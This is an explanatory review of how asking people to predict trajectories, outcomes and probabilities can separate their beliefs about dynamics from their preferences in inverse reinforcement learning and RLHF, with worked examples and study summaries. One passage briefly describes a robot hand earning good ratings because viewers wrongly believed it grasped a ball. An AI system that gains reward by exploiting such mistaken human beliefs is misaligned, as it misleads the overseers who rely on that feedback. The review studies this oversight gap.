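# Measuring people's beliefs about dynamics by asking them to predict trajectories and outcomes

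## Why choices alone do not show what a person expects

People who build robots, game-playing programs and chatbots often cannot write down exactly what they want the system to do, so they let it learn from human choices. They show someone two behaviours and record which one the person prefers, or they watch someone do the job and look for a goal that would explain what the person did. In both cases the system has to infer what the person wants from their choices, but those choices also depend on what the person expects to happen. A driver who wrongly expects ice on a bridge will take another road, and a system that ignores this expectation will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge.

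One remedy is to ask people what they expect. A prediction query is a question about what will happen next, where something will end up, or how likely an outcome is. Examples include "Where will the ball land?" and "How often will the robot drop the cup?" The reply is a stated belief, which a system can use as evidence alongside the person's choices. Work on this idea comes from machine learning, the psychology of intuitive physics, and the economics of surveys and experiments.

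The dynamics of an environment are the rules by which a situation and an action lead to the next situation, written as T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. A person's internal dynamics model is their belief about these rules, whether or not it is correct. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or outcome according to how much a person values it. Preference data record which of two or more behaviours or outcomes people preferred, and a labeller is a person who supplies these data. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from observed behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it.

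*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the writing to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student made a bad prediction, and nobody who knows students would infer that this one wanted to lose sleep and be late. But most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. Because random errors don't lean in either direction, this assumption gives no grounds for preferring "wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work" to "wanted to finish even later and overestimated it".

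Comparisons between behaviours have the same weakness. Labellers often see only a fragment of what a robot does and judge it partly by what they think comes next, so that, in an example from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a mistaken idea of the map can make a step away from the goal look like progress. Beliefs about the machine matter as well as beliefs about the map. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, reports a human study in which labellers' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on preference data.)

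### A cliff and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a path along the edge of a cliff or by an inland road that takes 2 more units of time. A labeller sees both routes on a map, but not how either trip ends, and picks one. Let p be the probability the labeller assigns to the robot falling off the cliff path, and let c be the penalty the labeller attaches to a fall, in the same units of time. For this labeller, the cliff path has an expected penalty of pc and the inland road has a penalty of 2, so the inland road is better by pc − 2.

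People are not perfectly consistent, and the standard allowance for that is the logistic choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage:

P(inland) = 1 / (1 + e^−(pc − 2))

The labeller picks the inland road half the time when neither road has an advantage, and 73% of the time when the inland road has an advantage of 1. So if the labeller goes inland 73% of the time, the inland road's advantage, pc − 2, must equal 1, and pc must equal 3.

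Records of people's choices determine only the product of the probability they assign to a fall and the penalty they attach to it. Ana, who thinks falls are rare but dreads them, can therefore have the same product as Ben, who thinks they are common but minds them much less.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of a fall, p | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Penalty for a fall, c | 60 | 10 |
| Product, pc | 3 | 3 |
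| Chooses inland when the detour costs 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Chooses inland when the detour costs 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Chooses inland when the detour costs 4 | 27% | 27% |
| Expected cost of the cliff path if the true probability is 0.05 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Better route, given a detour of 2 | inland | cliff |

If the true probability is 0.05, a robot that serves Ana should go inland, because her expected loss is 3 units of time on the cliff path and 2 on the inland road. A robot that serves Ben should take the cliff path, where his expected loss is only 0.5. Ben usually picks the inland road himself because he overestimates the danger sixfold, but he would presumably want the robot to act on the real risk. Treating Ben as if he were Ana loses him 1.5 units of time per trip on average, and treating Ana as if she were Ben loses her 1.

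More comparisons of the same kind do not help. As the middle rows of the table show, Ana and Ben choose at identical rates whether the detour is longer or shorter, so a million comparisons would give pc to several decimal places without separating them. Adding another cliff path with a narrower ledge does not help either. If the labeller's choices there imply a product of 6, the labeller must think the narrow ledge is twice as dangerous, but doubling c and halving both probabilities still fits every choice equally well. This is a failure of identification, which means that the data, however plentiful, cannot single out one explanation among several. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it does not shrink as records accumulate.

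Asking each person for p, the probability of a fall, resolves the ambiguity. Asked how many of 100 trips along the cliff would end in a fall, Ben says 30 and Ana says 5. Since pc is fixed at 3, Ben's penalty c is 3 / 0.30 = 10 and Ana's is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The answer does not have to be very exact. At a true probability of 0.05, the inland road is better whenever c is above 40, which means whenever the believed probability is below 3 / 40 = 0.075. Ben's best route would be the same if he had said 20 or 40 instead of 30. A labeller who wavers between 5 and 10 is a harder case, because those answers fall on opposite sides of the 0.075 threshold.

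Choices can also separate beliefs from values if the labeller has nothing left to predict about the options. For example, when the choice is between a robot that has definitely fallen and one that arrives 20 units late, Ana chooses the late robot and Ben chooses the fallen one, whatever they believe about p. Such comparisons are hard to construct outside toy examples. How bad a fall is depends on whether the robot can be repaired and who is standing underneath, and the labeller has beliefs about that too.

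The calculation also uses the cost of time as its unit of measurement and assumes that the amount of randomness in the labeller's choices is known. If the labeller is twice as erratic, the rule becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(pc − 2)/2), and the same 73% now implies a product of 4. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which estimates people's beliefs from their choices in laboratory experiments, has the same problem. Its choice rule depends on the size of the reward and the size of the noise only through their ratio, so no set of choices can separate them. In the cliff example, a designer can estimate the noise by varying the length of the detour and measuring how sharply the choices respond, but only because a unit of time has a fixed cost. Finally, the calculation assumes that the labeller weighs a fall by its probability, holds the same belief throughout, and cares only about time and falls, and not, for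 example, about the sea view.

### Manski's case for measuring expectations

Economists have the same problem on a larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning literature on inferring preferences from sequences of choices, and shows the difficulty by counting free numbers. A full description of someone's behaviour gives the probability of each action in each situation. An explanation of that behaviour consists of a reward function, beliefs about dynamics and a rate at which the person discounts the future. For a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, the paper's formula gives 147 free numbers in the behaviour and 9,752 in the explanation. Beliefs account for nearly all of the difference, because they need a probability for every combination of square, move and next square.

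Researchers therefore have to assume either preferences or beliefs and infer the other. When the reward is obvious, they can infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players in which the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form beliefs can take, researchers can infer from the direction of serves what the players believe about their chances. Far more often, researchers assume beliefs and infer preferences. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective probabilities match the true ones. In the cliff example, that assumption sets p to 0.05 for everyone, so researchers would treat Ben as if he were Ana.

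The economist Charles Manski criticized that habit in a lecture to the Econometric Society. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what proposers would offer under two possible sets of preferences and three possible expectations about refusal.

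| Proposer's expectation | Offer if the proposer wants only money | Offer if the proposer values both payoffs equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer rises from nothing to half | one quarter | one half |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from nothing to half | one half | one half |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0 to 1 as the offer rises from nothing to everything | one half | two thirds |

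Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are purely selfish. Suppose a selfish proposer with the expectation in the bottom row offers x of 10 dollars. The proposer keeps 10 − x dollars with probability x/10, so the average payoff is highest at x = 5, even with no concern for fairness. An offer of a quarter or two thirds would reveal the proposer's type, but the even split, which experimenters commonly see, does not.

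Manski's other example comes from research on why young people go to college. Economists have made different assumptions about whether students consider their own ability when forecasting their income. If students ignore their ability but an economist assumes they consider it, the economist may conclude from their choices that they do not care at all about the financial return to college. As when Ben is mistaken for Ana, a wrong assumption about expectations leads to a wrong conclusion about values.

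Manski has a strong argument against assuming rational expectations. A student who tries to work out the return to schooling faces the same problem as a labour economist, with less data and no training, and labour economists disagree with one another. Manski writes that it seems "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that ordinary expectations are generally correct or nearly so. He proposed asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with the choice data, so that researchers could check their assumptions about expectations or drop them. Economists had already been asking such questions in surveys since the early 1990s, on topics such as job loss, future income and the stock market. Those questions mostly concern events in a respondent's life or in the economy, but the same argument applies to what people expect about the path of a robot.

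Knowing a person's beliefs does not fully reveal their values. Rawat and Rust note that even when the dynamics and the discount rate are known, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but to different behaviour once the environment changes. Researchers need more information, such as the reward for one action in each situation. In the cliff example, the penalty for taking longer provides that information.

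### The general result

Wrong beliefs about dynamics are only one reason people fall short of their goals. People also forget, give in to temptation and plan only a few steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, combined all of these into a "planner", which turns a person's reward function into behaviour. They then asked whether someone who knew the person's behaviour perfectly and also knew the true dynamics could work out the planner and the reward function separately.

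Behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. Examples are that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or that they want, at each moment, precisely the action they take. If one explanation says that a person competently pursues a goal, an explanation that says they want the opposite and reliably act against that desire is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally and without proof, that a realistic account of human biases needs far more detail than any of these.

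They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that the behaviour itself cannot supply. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a later theoretical result, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, that if those assumptions give a wrong model of behaviour, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too.

The theorem also applies to prediction queries, because answering a question is behaviour. To infer a belief of 0.30 from the answer "thirty in a hundred", researchers must assume that people with no reason to mislead report roughly what they expect. This is a much weaker assumption than that people's expectations are correct or that they plan well, and researchers can compare the reports with what the same people go on to do.

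### Inferring beliefs from actions

Unlike Manski, machine-learning researchers at first worked with inferred beliefs, which a researcher estimates from people's choices or actions without asking them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that weighed how well different combinations of preferences, false beliefs and weaknesses of will explained a person's route through a small grid of restaurants. In one case, someone takes a roundabout way to a vegetarian café while a nearby noodle shop is closed. The walker may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The program correctly treated both explanations as possible given the evidence, but it could not determine which was true.

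The best-known attempt to infer beliefs about dynamics in particular came two years later, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). It starts from the idea that a move that looks clumsy in the real world may be a good move in the world as the player imagines it. If so, clumsy moves are evidence of how the player thinks the world works.

Their method rests on two equations. One is a choice rule of the same family as the one in the cliff example. In situation s, a player takes action a with a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the long-run value that the player attaches to the action. The other, the soft Bellman equation, states where that value comes from:

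Q(s,a) = expected value of [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′|s,a)

Here R is the reward for the step, γ discounts the future, and V(s′) is the value of the next situation, calculated as the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the actions available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and that situation depends on T. Inverse reinforcement learning normally sets T to the real dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead treated T as the player's internal dynamics model, gave players tasks with a known R, and solved for T.

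They could not fit T directly to a recording of play, because a recording contains the situation that followed each action, not the one the player expected. Their program instead searches for one internal dynamics model T, shared by all the tasks, and a separate set of values Q for each task, since each task has its own reward. The search makes the recorded actions as probable as possible while satisfying the soft Bellman equation, though in practice it allows small violations of the equation and penalizes them.

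Inferring a player's beliefs from their choices requires several tasks that share the same dynamics. With a single task, any choices could be explained by supposing the player believes that every action, from anywhere, leads straight to the target. Such a player would have no reason to prefer one button to another, so nothing they pressed would count as a mistake. This explanation stops working when the player has to reach many different targets with the same buttons, because a single set of beliefs has to account for all of the attempts. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model to next situations that some real action could have produced, which assumes that the player may be wrong about what each button does but not about what is physically possible.

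The method worked well in simulation. The researchers built an artificial user who pressed the wrong keys on a grid of 49 squares because its key labels were scrambled, and the program recovered the scrambling more accurately as the number of tasks grew. Another artificial user steered a moving point as though inertia did not exist, and the model fitted to it had no inertia. Without the known rewards, a program that estimated rewards and internal dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' two-stage method, which is roughly what one would expect from the theory.

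The researchers then tested the method on people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine tasks, which differed in the location of the landing site. The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's physics as candidate internal models. The players crashed often, and the physics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed, weaker forces and gentler motion than the real game. The researchers used the fitted model to build an assistant. It took each key press, worked out where a player with that internal model would expect to go, and fired whichever thruster would get there in the real game. Assisted players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out"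 rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The assistance clearly worked, but it is less clear whether the fitted model matched what the players believed. Nobody asked them to predict anything, so their true internal models stayed unknown. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the assistant's success to give confidence in the model. But the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes about it. A player who knew how fast the lander would drop but could not press the keys in time would leave much the same record as one who expected it to drop slowly. Reddy and colleagues also raise the related possibility that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too much work. The fitted model also came out the same for each individual player as for the players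 before them, which is a little odd. Either all twelve shared one misconception, or the method was too coarse to tell them apart.

Inferring beliefs from choices was appealing at the time because it doesn't require interrupting people or asking them to put their beliefs into words. Reddy and colleagues suggested using it to study young children's ideas about physics without questioning them. But it requires many tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows. The following year, Shah and colleagues used such tasks to learn a person's whole planner with a neural network. They found a benefit, but it was smaller than the accuracy they lost by replacing an exact planning calculation with a learned one.

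On a questionnaire, the lander players rated whether they "intuitively understood the physics of the game", and their average rating was 4.58 out of 7 when they played unassisted. Collecting their predictions too would only have required pausing the screen and asking where the lander would be a second later if they pressed nothing. Some researchers have since collected both predictions and choices from the same people.

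## Deciding which expectation to ask about

If the Lunar Lander players had been asked where the craft would be a second later with no keys pressed, their answers would have measured their beliefs about gravity and momentum. The answer to "Where will the lander come down?" also depends on which thrusters the player expects to fire and how much they trust their own timing. For example, a player who understood the physics perfectly but knew they were slow on the keys would predict a crash.

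A researcher therefore has to choose which expectation to measure before writing the question. There are four main candidates.

| What the question asks for | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The next situation after a given action | You push the mouse 2 cm to the right. Where does the cursor stop? | Beliefs about the dynamics over one step |
| The path or end point of an object | A ball rolls off a ledge. Where does it land? | Beliefs about the dynamics over many steps, and about how the object was moving at the start |
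| The probability of an event | On how many of 100 trips will the robot fall off the cliff? | Beliefs about the dynamics, and about the machine's choices if the event depends on them |
| What a machine will go on to do | Where will the robot be in ten seconds? | Beliefs about how the machine chooses, and about the dynamics |

Asking about the next situation comes closest to measuring T(s′|s,a) directly, but one step is often too short for a wrong belief to show. Suppose a coasting car keeps 95% of its speed from each second to the next, and a driver believes it keeps 90%. If the car starts at 10 metres per second, the driver's prediction for one second later is off by only half a metre per second. If a researcher instead asks how far the car will roll before it stops, the driver's belief implies about 100 metres, when the truth is about 200. Questions about end points magnify small errors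 in belief, but the answers also reflect any mistakes the person makes in working them out.

When the outcome is uncertain, asking for a single end point is not enough. A labeller who thinks the robot usually arrives but sometimes falls cannot express that by pointing to a spot on a map. They need to give a probability, as Ben did with his 30 falls in 100 trips.

### Separating the physics from the machine's choices

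A machine's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability that it takes action a in situation s. If a person has beliefs about both the policy and the dynamics, the chance they give to the next situation is

P(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) T(s′|s,a), summed over the actions a

A person's answer to "What will the robot do next?" combines several beliefs, so it cannot show which one is wrong. Ben may predict 30 falls in 100 trips because he thinks the robot strays onto the loose outer edge of the path on 30 trips and falls every time, or because he thinks it strays on 60 trips and the edge gives way half the time.

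If the question fixes the action, the answer doesn't depend on what Ben believes about the policy. For example, it could ask, "Suppose an operator steers the robot onto the outer edge on 100 trips. How many times does it fall?" Ben would say 100 if he distrusts the edge completely, and 50 if he thinks it holds half the time. Dividing the 30 falls he predicted by this answer gives the share of trips on which he expects the robot to steer onto the edge.

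The total was enough to work out how much Ben minds a fall, but the split matters when the robot changes. If engineers improve the steering so that the robot strays on only 10 trips in 100, and tell Ben, he will expect 10 falls if he thinks the robot falls every time it strays, or 5 if he thinks it falls half the time. A system that recorded only the total would not have enough information to interpret his next set of preferences.

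The question says that an operator following a fixed schedule chooses the robot's actions, so that people don't treat those actions as evidence of what the robot has detected. If the robot chose its own actions, people who heard that it turned towards the edge might suppose that its sensors had found firm ground there, and predict fewer falls.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, separate the two kinds of belief in the same way. Their formula for how a person values a move applies the transition rule to each thing the person thinks a nearby robot might do, then averages the results. They assume that the person knows the transition rule and is unsure only about what the robot will do.

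A small example in Dandekar shows that labellers can disagree solely because they hold different beliefs about the agent's policy. An agent can make a safe move, which ends in a payoff of zero, or a risky move, which leads to a fork where the agent picks a winning or a losing branch. Every action has a deterministic result, which the labellers know. The risky move is bad only if the agent would take the losing branch more than half the time, so two labellers can disagree about the move if they expect the agent to choose differently at the fork. Asking them what happens when the agent takes the losing branch would not reveal this disagreement, because both would answer correctly.

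The researcher partly decides where the policy ends and the dynamics begin. If a robot receives the command "left" and goes right one time in ten, the fault lies in the dynamics (slippery wheels, say) if "action" means the command, and in the policy if "action" means the movement. Dandekar also reports a simulation of this sort of unreliability. An artificial agent crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random, and an artificial labeller gave preferences based on an assumed rate of random moves, which could be wrong. When the agent moved at random 30% of the time, training on the preferences of a labeller who assumed the correct rate gave an average score of −3.70, against −4.07 for a labeller who assumed a perfect agent. At a true rate of 10%, however, the labeller who assumed a perfect agent produced the better score, 3.11 against 1.47. A researcher can measure a belief like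 this by asking people how often the robot goes where it is told, without settling whether its errors count as policy or dynamics.

Questions about the probability of an event have to specify the policy too. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025) asked 238 people to read the rules of unfamiliar board games and estimate how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. Both questions told people to assume that the players "play reasonably". The rules fixed the dynamics completely, so the answers depended on what people took reasonable play to be and how well they could imagine it. A simulated player that looks one move ahead explained 81% of the variation between games in people's average estimates, while a stronger one that searches about five moves ahead explained 65%. People seem to have taken "reasonably"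 to mean roughly how a sensible beginner would play, so a researcher who had expert play in mind would have misread their answers.

### Beliefs about what has just happened

People can also be wrong about what a machine has already done. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it good marks. They may have made this mistake even though they understood the dynamics well.

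Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this example to argue that a system should credit feedback to the behaviour that the person believed they saw. Earlier theory had treated such a belief as a probability distribution over every possible sequence of situations, which Lang and Forré think is unrealistic. They suppose instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each present to some degree. The true value of a behaviour and the feedback that a person gives on it are then

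value = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (how much the person likes it)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (how much the person likes it)

Suppose a viewer values grasping a ball at 10. The hand is only in front of the ball, so the actual strength of "grasped" is 0, but the viewer believes it is 0.9 and gives feedback of 9. A system that assumes the viewer's belief is correct will learn that holding a hand in front of a ball is worth 9. If the system is also given the viewer's belief of 0.9, it can divide 9 by 0.9 and learn that grasping is worth 10.

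As with Ana and Ben, identification can fail. If a viewer believes in every video that the ball is lifted exactly as much as it is grasped, the feedback reveals only the combined value of lifting and grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the viewer's beliefs about the available videos span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. Here, the viewer would need to see some videos in which they believe the hand grasped the ball without lifting it.

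Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with people. They also suggest building the model of people's beliefs from large pretrained AI models, because nobody has a full list of the features people use. For a feature that a designer already knows about, it is simpler to ask people a question such as "Is the hand holding the ball in this picture?"

A researcher who wants to measure beliefs about dynamics should first ask people what they believe about the current state, or tell them what it is. Otherwise, someone who answers "no" to "Will the ball go up when the hand goes up?" might expect the grip to slip, or might see that the hand is empty.

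### What people expect of machines

Most studies of predictions about machines ask about a machine's choices or abilities. The physics is either simple or absent.

Dandekar's human study randomly assigned people to watch a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook smoothly, a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, or no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car saved time with a maneuver that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking, while the other was more cautious. The study recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and its analysis used 138 of them, 46 in each group.

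People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash will be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they will be less cautious. People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant labellers.

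To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the study asked people to write which skills the car should learn in order to drive better. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how safe the car sounded, and the scores were lower after the crash video. The lower scores are reasonable evidence that the video changed people's opinion of the car, but they don't measure what people expected the car to do. Someone who writes "it should learn to overtake" may expect a collision in one attempt out of ten or one out of a thousand.

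In Dandekar's own model of preferences, the labeller judges each action by how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour, given what the labeller believes the agent will do afterwards. Measuring that belief requires a more exact question. A suitable one would pause the clip as the car pulls out and ask how many of 100 such attempts would end with the car safely back in its lane. The question should also specify whether it is about the car as it drives today, which labellers have seen, or the future version their preferences will train, which may drive differently.

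For language models, the closest equivalent is asking people whether the model will answer a question correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such predictions for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each person saw a test question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles, and the survey did not name a model.

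For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their estimates. When they did generalize, they followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, learned to predict fairly well. According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). They also expect similar questions to be equally easy, which was not always true for language models. One model correctly tracked which footballer was in which position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

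Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the real performance of eight models. People's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not, but worst for a user who demands 99% confidence, because GPT-4's good answers made people too sure of it. The differences at the 99% level were slight (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and the expectations in this comparison came from BERT. The eight models are long obsolete, though people's habits of generalizing may last longer. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

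Later studies have asked people to predict a model's choices in problems that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic decisions, such as how much to bet or how much money to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user. When dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the model's.

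People also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. When the sum was 300 tokens, people who gave away 10 more tokens expected GPT-4o to give about 4 more. The pattern also appeared in a problem that people had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. People who used AI more often were no more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, people projected their tastes onto other people to roughly the same degree.

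Predictions of a robot's actions may not provide evidence about beliefs that is separate from evidence about preferences. A labeller who hates risk may predict that the robot will take the inland road because the labeller would, so the stated belief is partly a second report of the preference. Asking what will happen after a given action should reduce the problem, because the labeller no longer has to imagine the robot's goals. It may not remove it entirely, since people can also be optimistic or pessimistic about physics. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people to predict a chatbot's personality from the instructions they had given it. Their predictions correlated with measurements taken inside the model, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated how much the chatbot would flatter them, possibly because of wishful thinking.

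Researchers who ask people to predict a machine's movement also need to state its goal. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to work it out quickly. A robot arm that swings wide to the right on its way to the right-hand cup makes its goal clear, but it doesn't take the path that people who knew the goal would have predicted. If a researcher asks where the arm will go next without saying which cup it is reaching for, the answer combines a guess about the goal with a belief about how the arm moves.

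People also need some experience of a machine before they can predict it, and that experience teaches several things at once. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people predicted the next five steps of a scripted character in a small grid world. They first watched three complete examples of its behaviour so that they could learn both the dynamics of the grid and the kinds of thing a character might do. A wrong prediction could therefore come from a mistake about either, and finding out which would take a few questions that fix the character's action and ask what happens next.

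A single word can change which expectation a question measures. In another of their board-game experiments, Collins and colleagues showed videos of two people playing and stopped each video three times. Participants marked likely next moves on 249 board positions, and 304 of the 314 participants passed the quality checks. Collins and colleagues describe the marks as predictions, but their instructions asked where the player should move next. "Should" and "will" have the same answer only if the viewer thinks the player is competent. A viewer who has just watched someone miss an obvious win may expect them to miss it again, but will still mark the winning square if asked where the player should move. A study of a robot's mistakes therefore has to ask what the robot will do.

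### Choosing scenes on which beliefs disagree

People can make a correct prediction from an incorrect belief. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 hidden rules. After some practice, people predicted which of two new posts the rule would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the rule followed a single familiar idea, such as recency, in the way people would apply it themselves. For the other rules, they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

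8% of the participants scored at least 80% while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. When the rule counted only likes, for example, people often thought that retweets, replies and views mattered as well. Popular posts tend to have many of all four, so people could answer correctly using the wrong rule. To catch the mistake, a researcher would need to compare a post that has many likes and few retweets with one that has few likes and many retweets.

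A wrong prediction can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a ball rolls off a level ledge 1.25 m high at 2 m/s, with gravity, g, at 10 m/s². The ball takes √(2h/g) to fall a height h, which is 0.5 seconds here, so it lands 1.0 m from the foot of the ledge. A person who predicts 1.25 m may believe that gravity is weaker, at 6.4 m/s², which would keep the ball in the air for 0.625 seconds. Or they may be right about gravity but think the ball was moving at 2.5 m/s, which would be a mistake about the situation rather than the dynamics, like seeing a grasp where there was none.

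An obvious next step is to try a different ledge, but this cannot help. The landing distance is

x = v√(2h/g) = (v/√g) × √(2h)

where v is the speed. The person's beliefs enter only through v/√g, which is 0.79 for both explanations, so they predict the same landing place from every height. Asking the person to draw the whole path is no better, because a slower ball in weaker gravity follows exactly the same curve as a faster ball in normal gravity. It just takes longer. The question that separates them is when the ball lands: 0.625 seconds for weak gravity and 0.5 seconds for high speed.

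The right question depends on which explanations the researcher is considering. Some people might expect the ball to travel straight out for a moment before it begins to fall, as in a cartoon. If that moment lasts 0.125 seconds, the ball covers an extra 0.25 m and also lands at 1.25 m.

| What the person believes | Landing place, 1.25 m ledge | Landing place, 5 m ledge | Landing time, 1.25 m ledge |
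|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 0.500 s |
| Gravity is 6.4 m/s² | 1.25 m | 2.50 m | 0.625 s |
| The speed is 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.50 m | 0.500 s |
| The ball goes straight for 0.125 s, then falls | 1.25 m | 2.25 m | 0.625 s |

The landing time cannot tell the cartoon belief from weak gravity. The higher ledge, which was useless before, now can.

The general rule is to choose the question with the largest expected information gain. Let θ stand for the candidate beliefs, q for a question and y for the possible answers, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expected gain is the uncertainty about the person's belief before the question, minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards:

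EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y|q) H(θ|y,q), summed over the answers y

If the three wrong beliefs in the table are equally likely and people answer exactly, the initial uncertainty is log₂3, or 1.58 bits. Repeating the question about the 1.25 m ledge gains nothing. Asking for the landing time has a one in three chance of identifying the belief, and otherwise leaves two equally likely beliefs, or 1 bit. The expected gain is therefore 1.58 − ⅔, or about 0.92 bits. Asking first for the landing place from the 5 m ledge has the same expected gain. But if the person has already given a landing time of 0.625 seconds, asking about the higher ledge gains 1 bit, and if they have said 0.5 seconds, it gains nothing. It therefore helps to recalculate the expected gains after every answer.

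The same quantity can be written in another way:

EIG(q) = H(y|q) − Σ P(θ) H(y|θ,q), summed over the beliefs θ

A good question is one whose answer is hard to guess in advance but would be easy to guess if we knew what the person believed. This rules out questions that are merely difficult. For example, the bounce of a rugby ball is so hard to predict that people's answers will vary a lot, but they will vary just as much among people who have the same idea of gravity.

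Imprecise answers reduce the gain, and a gap of 0.125 seconds is hard to judge by eye. The gap between weak gravity and high speed doubles to 0.25 seconds from a 5 m ledge and reaches 0.5 seconds from 20 m, so a higher ledge helps with timing questions unless people's errors grow as fast as the gap.

In an experiment by Brooks and Szafir, the scenes separated some beliefs much better than others. People steered a character across a grid past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, walked to a fixed spot or chased them. The researchers told people which kind of robot they faced, let them practise, and asked which way it would move next in a sample position. Anyone who answered wrongly went back to the instructions. The researchers then tried to infer from the moves of 92 people which robot each person believed they faced. The researchers were right 45.2% of the time, compared with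 25% for guessing.

Most of the errors confused the robot that stood still with the one walking to a fixed spot, or the random robot with the chaser. This makes sense because people can safely walk close to either robot in the harmless pair and will keep away from either one in the dangerous pair, so their moves showed little more than whether they felt safe. Asking where the robot will go next can separate the beliefs within each pair if the scene is one where those beliefs imply different moves. The choice of scene also matters for telling a chaser from a robot heading for the fixed spot, which in this experiment was the square where the person started. If the sample position shows the person still standing there, both robots will move the same way, and the answer won't distinguish those two beliefs.

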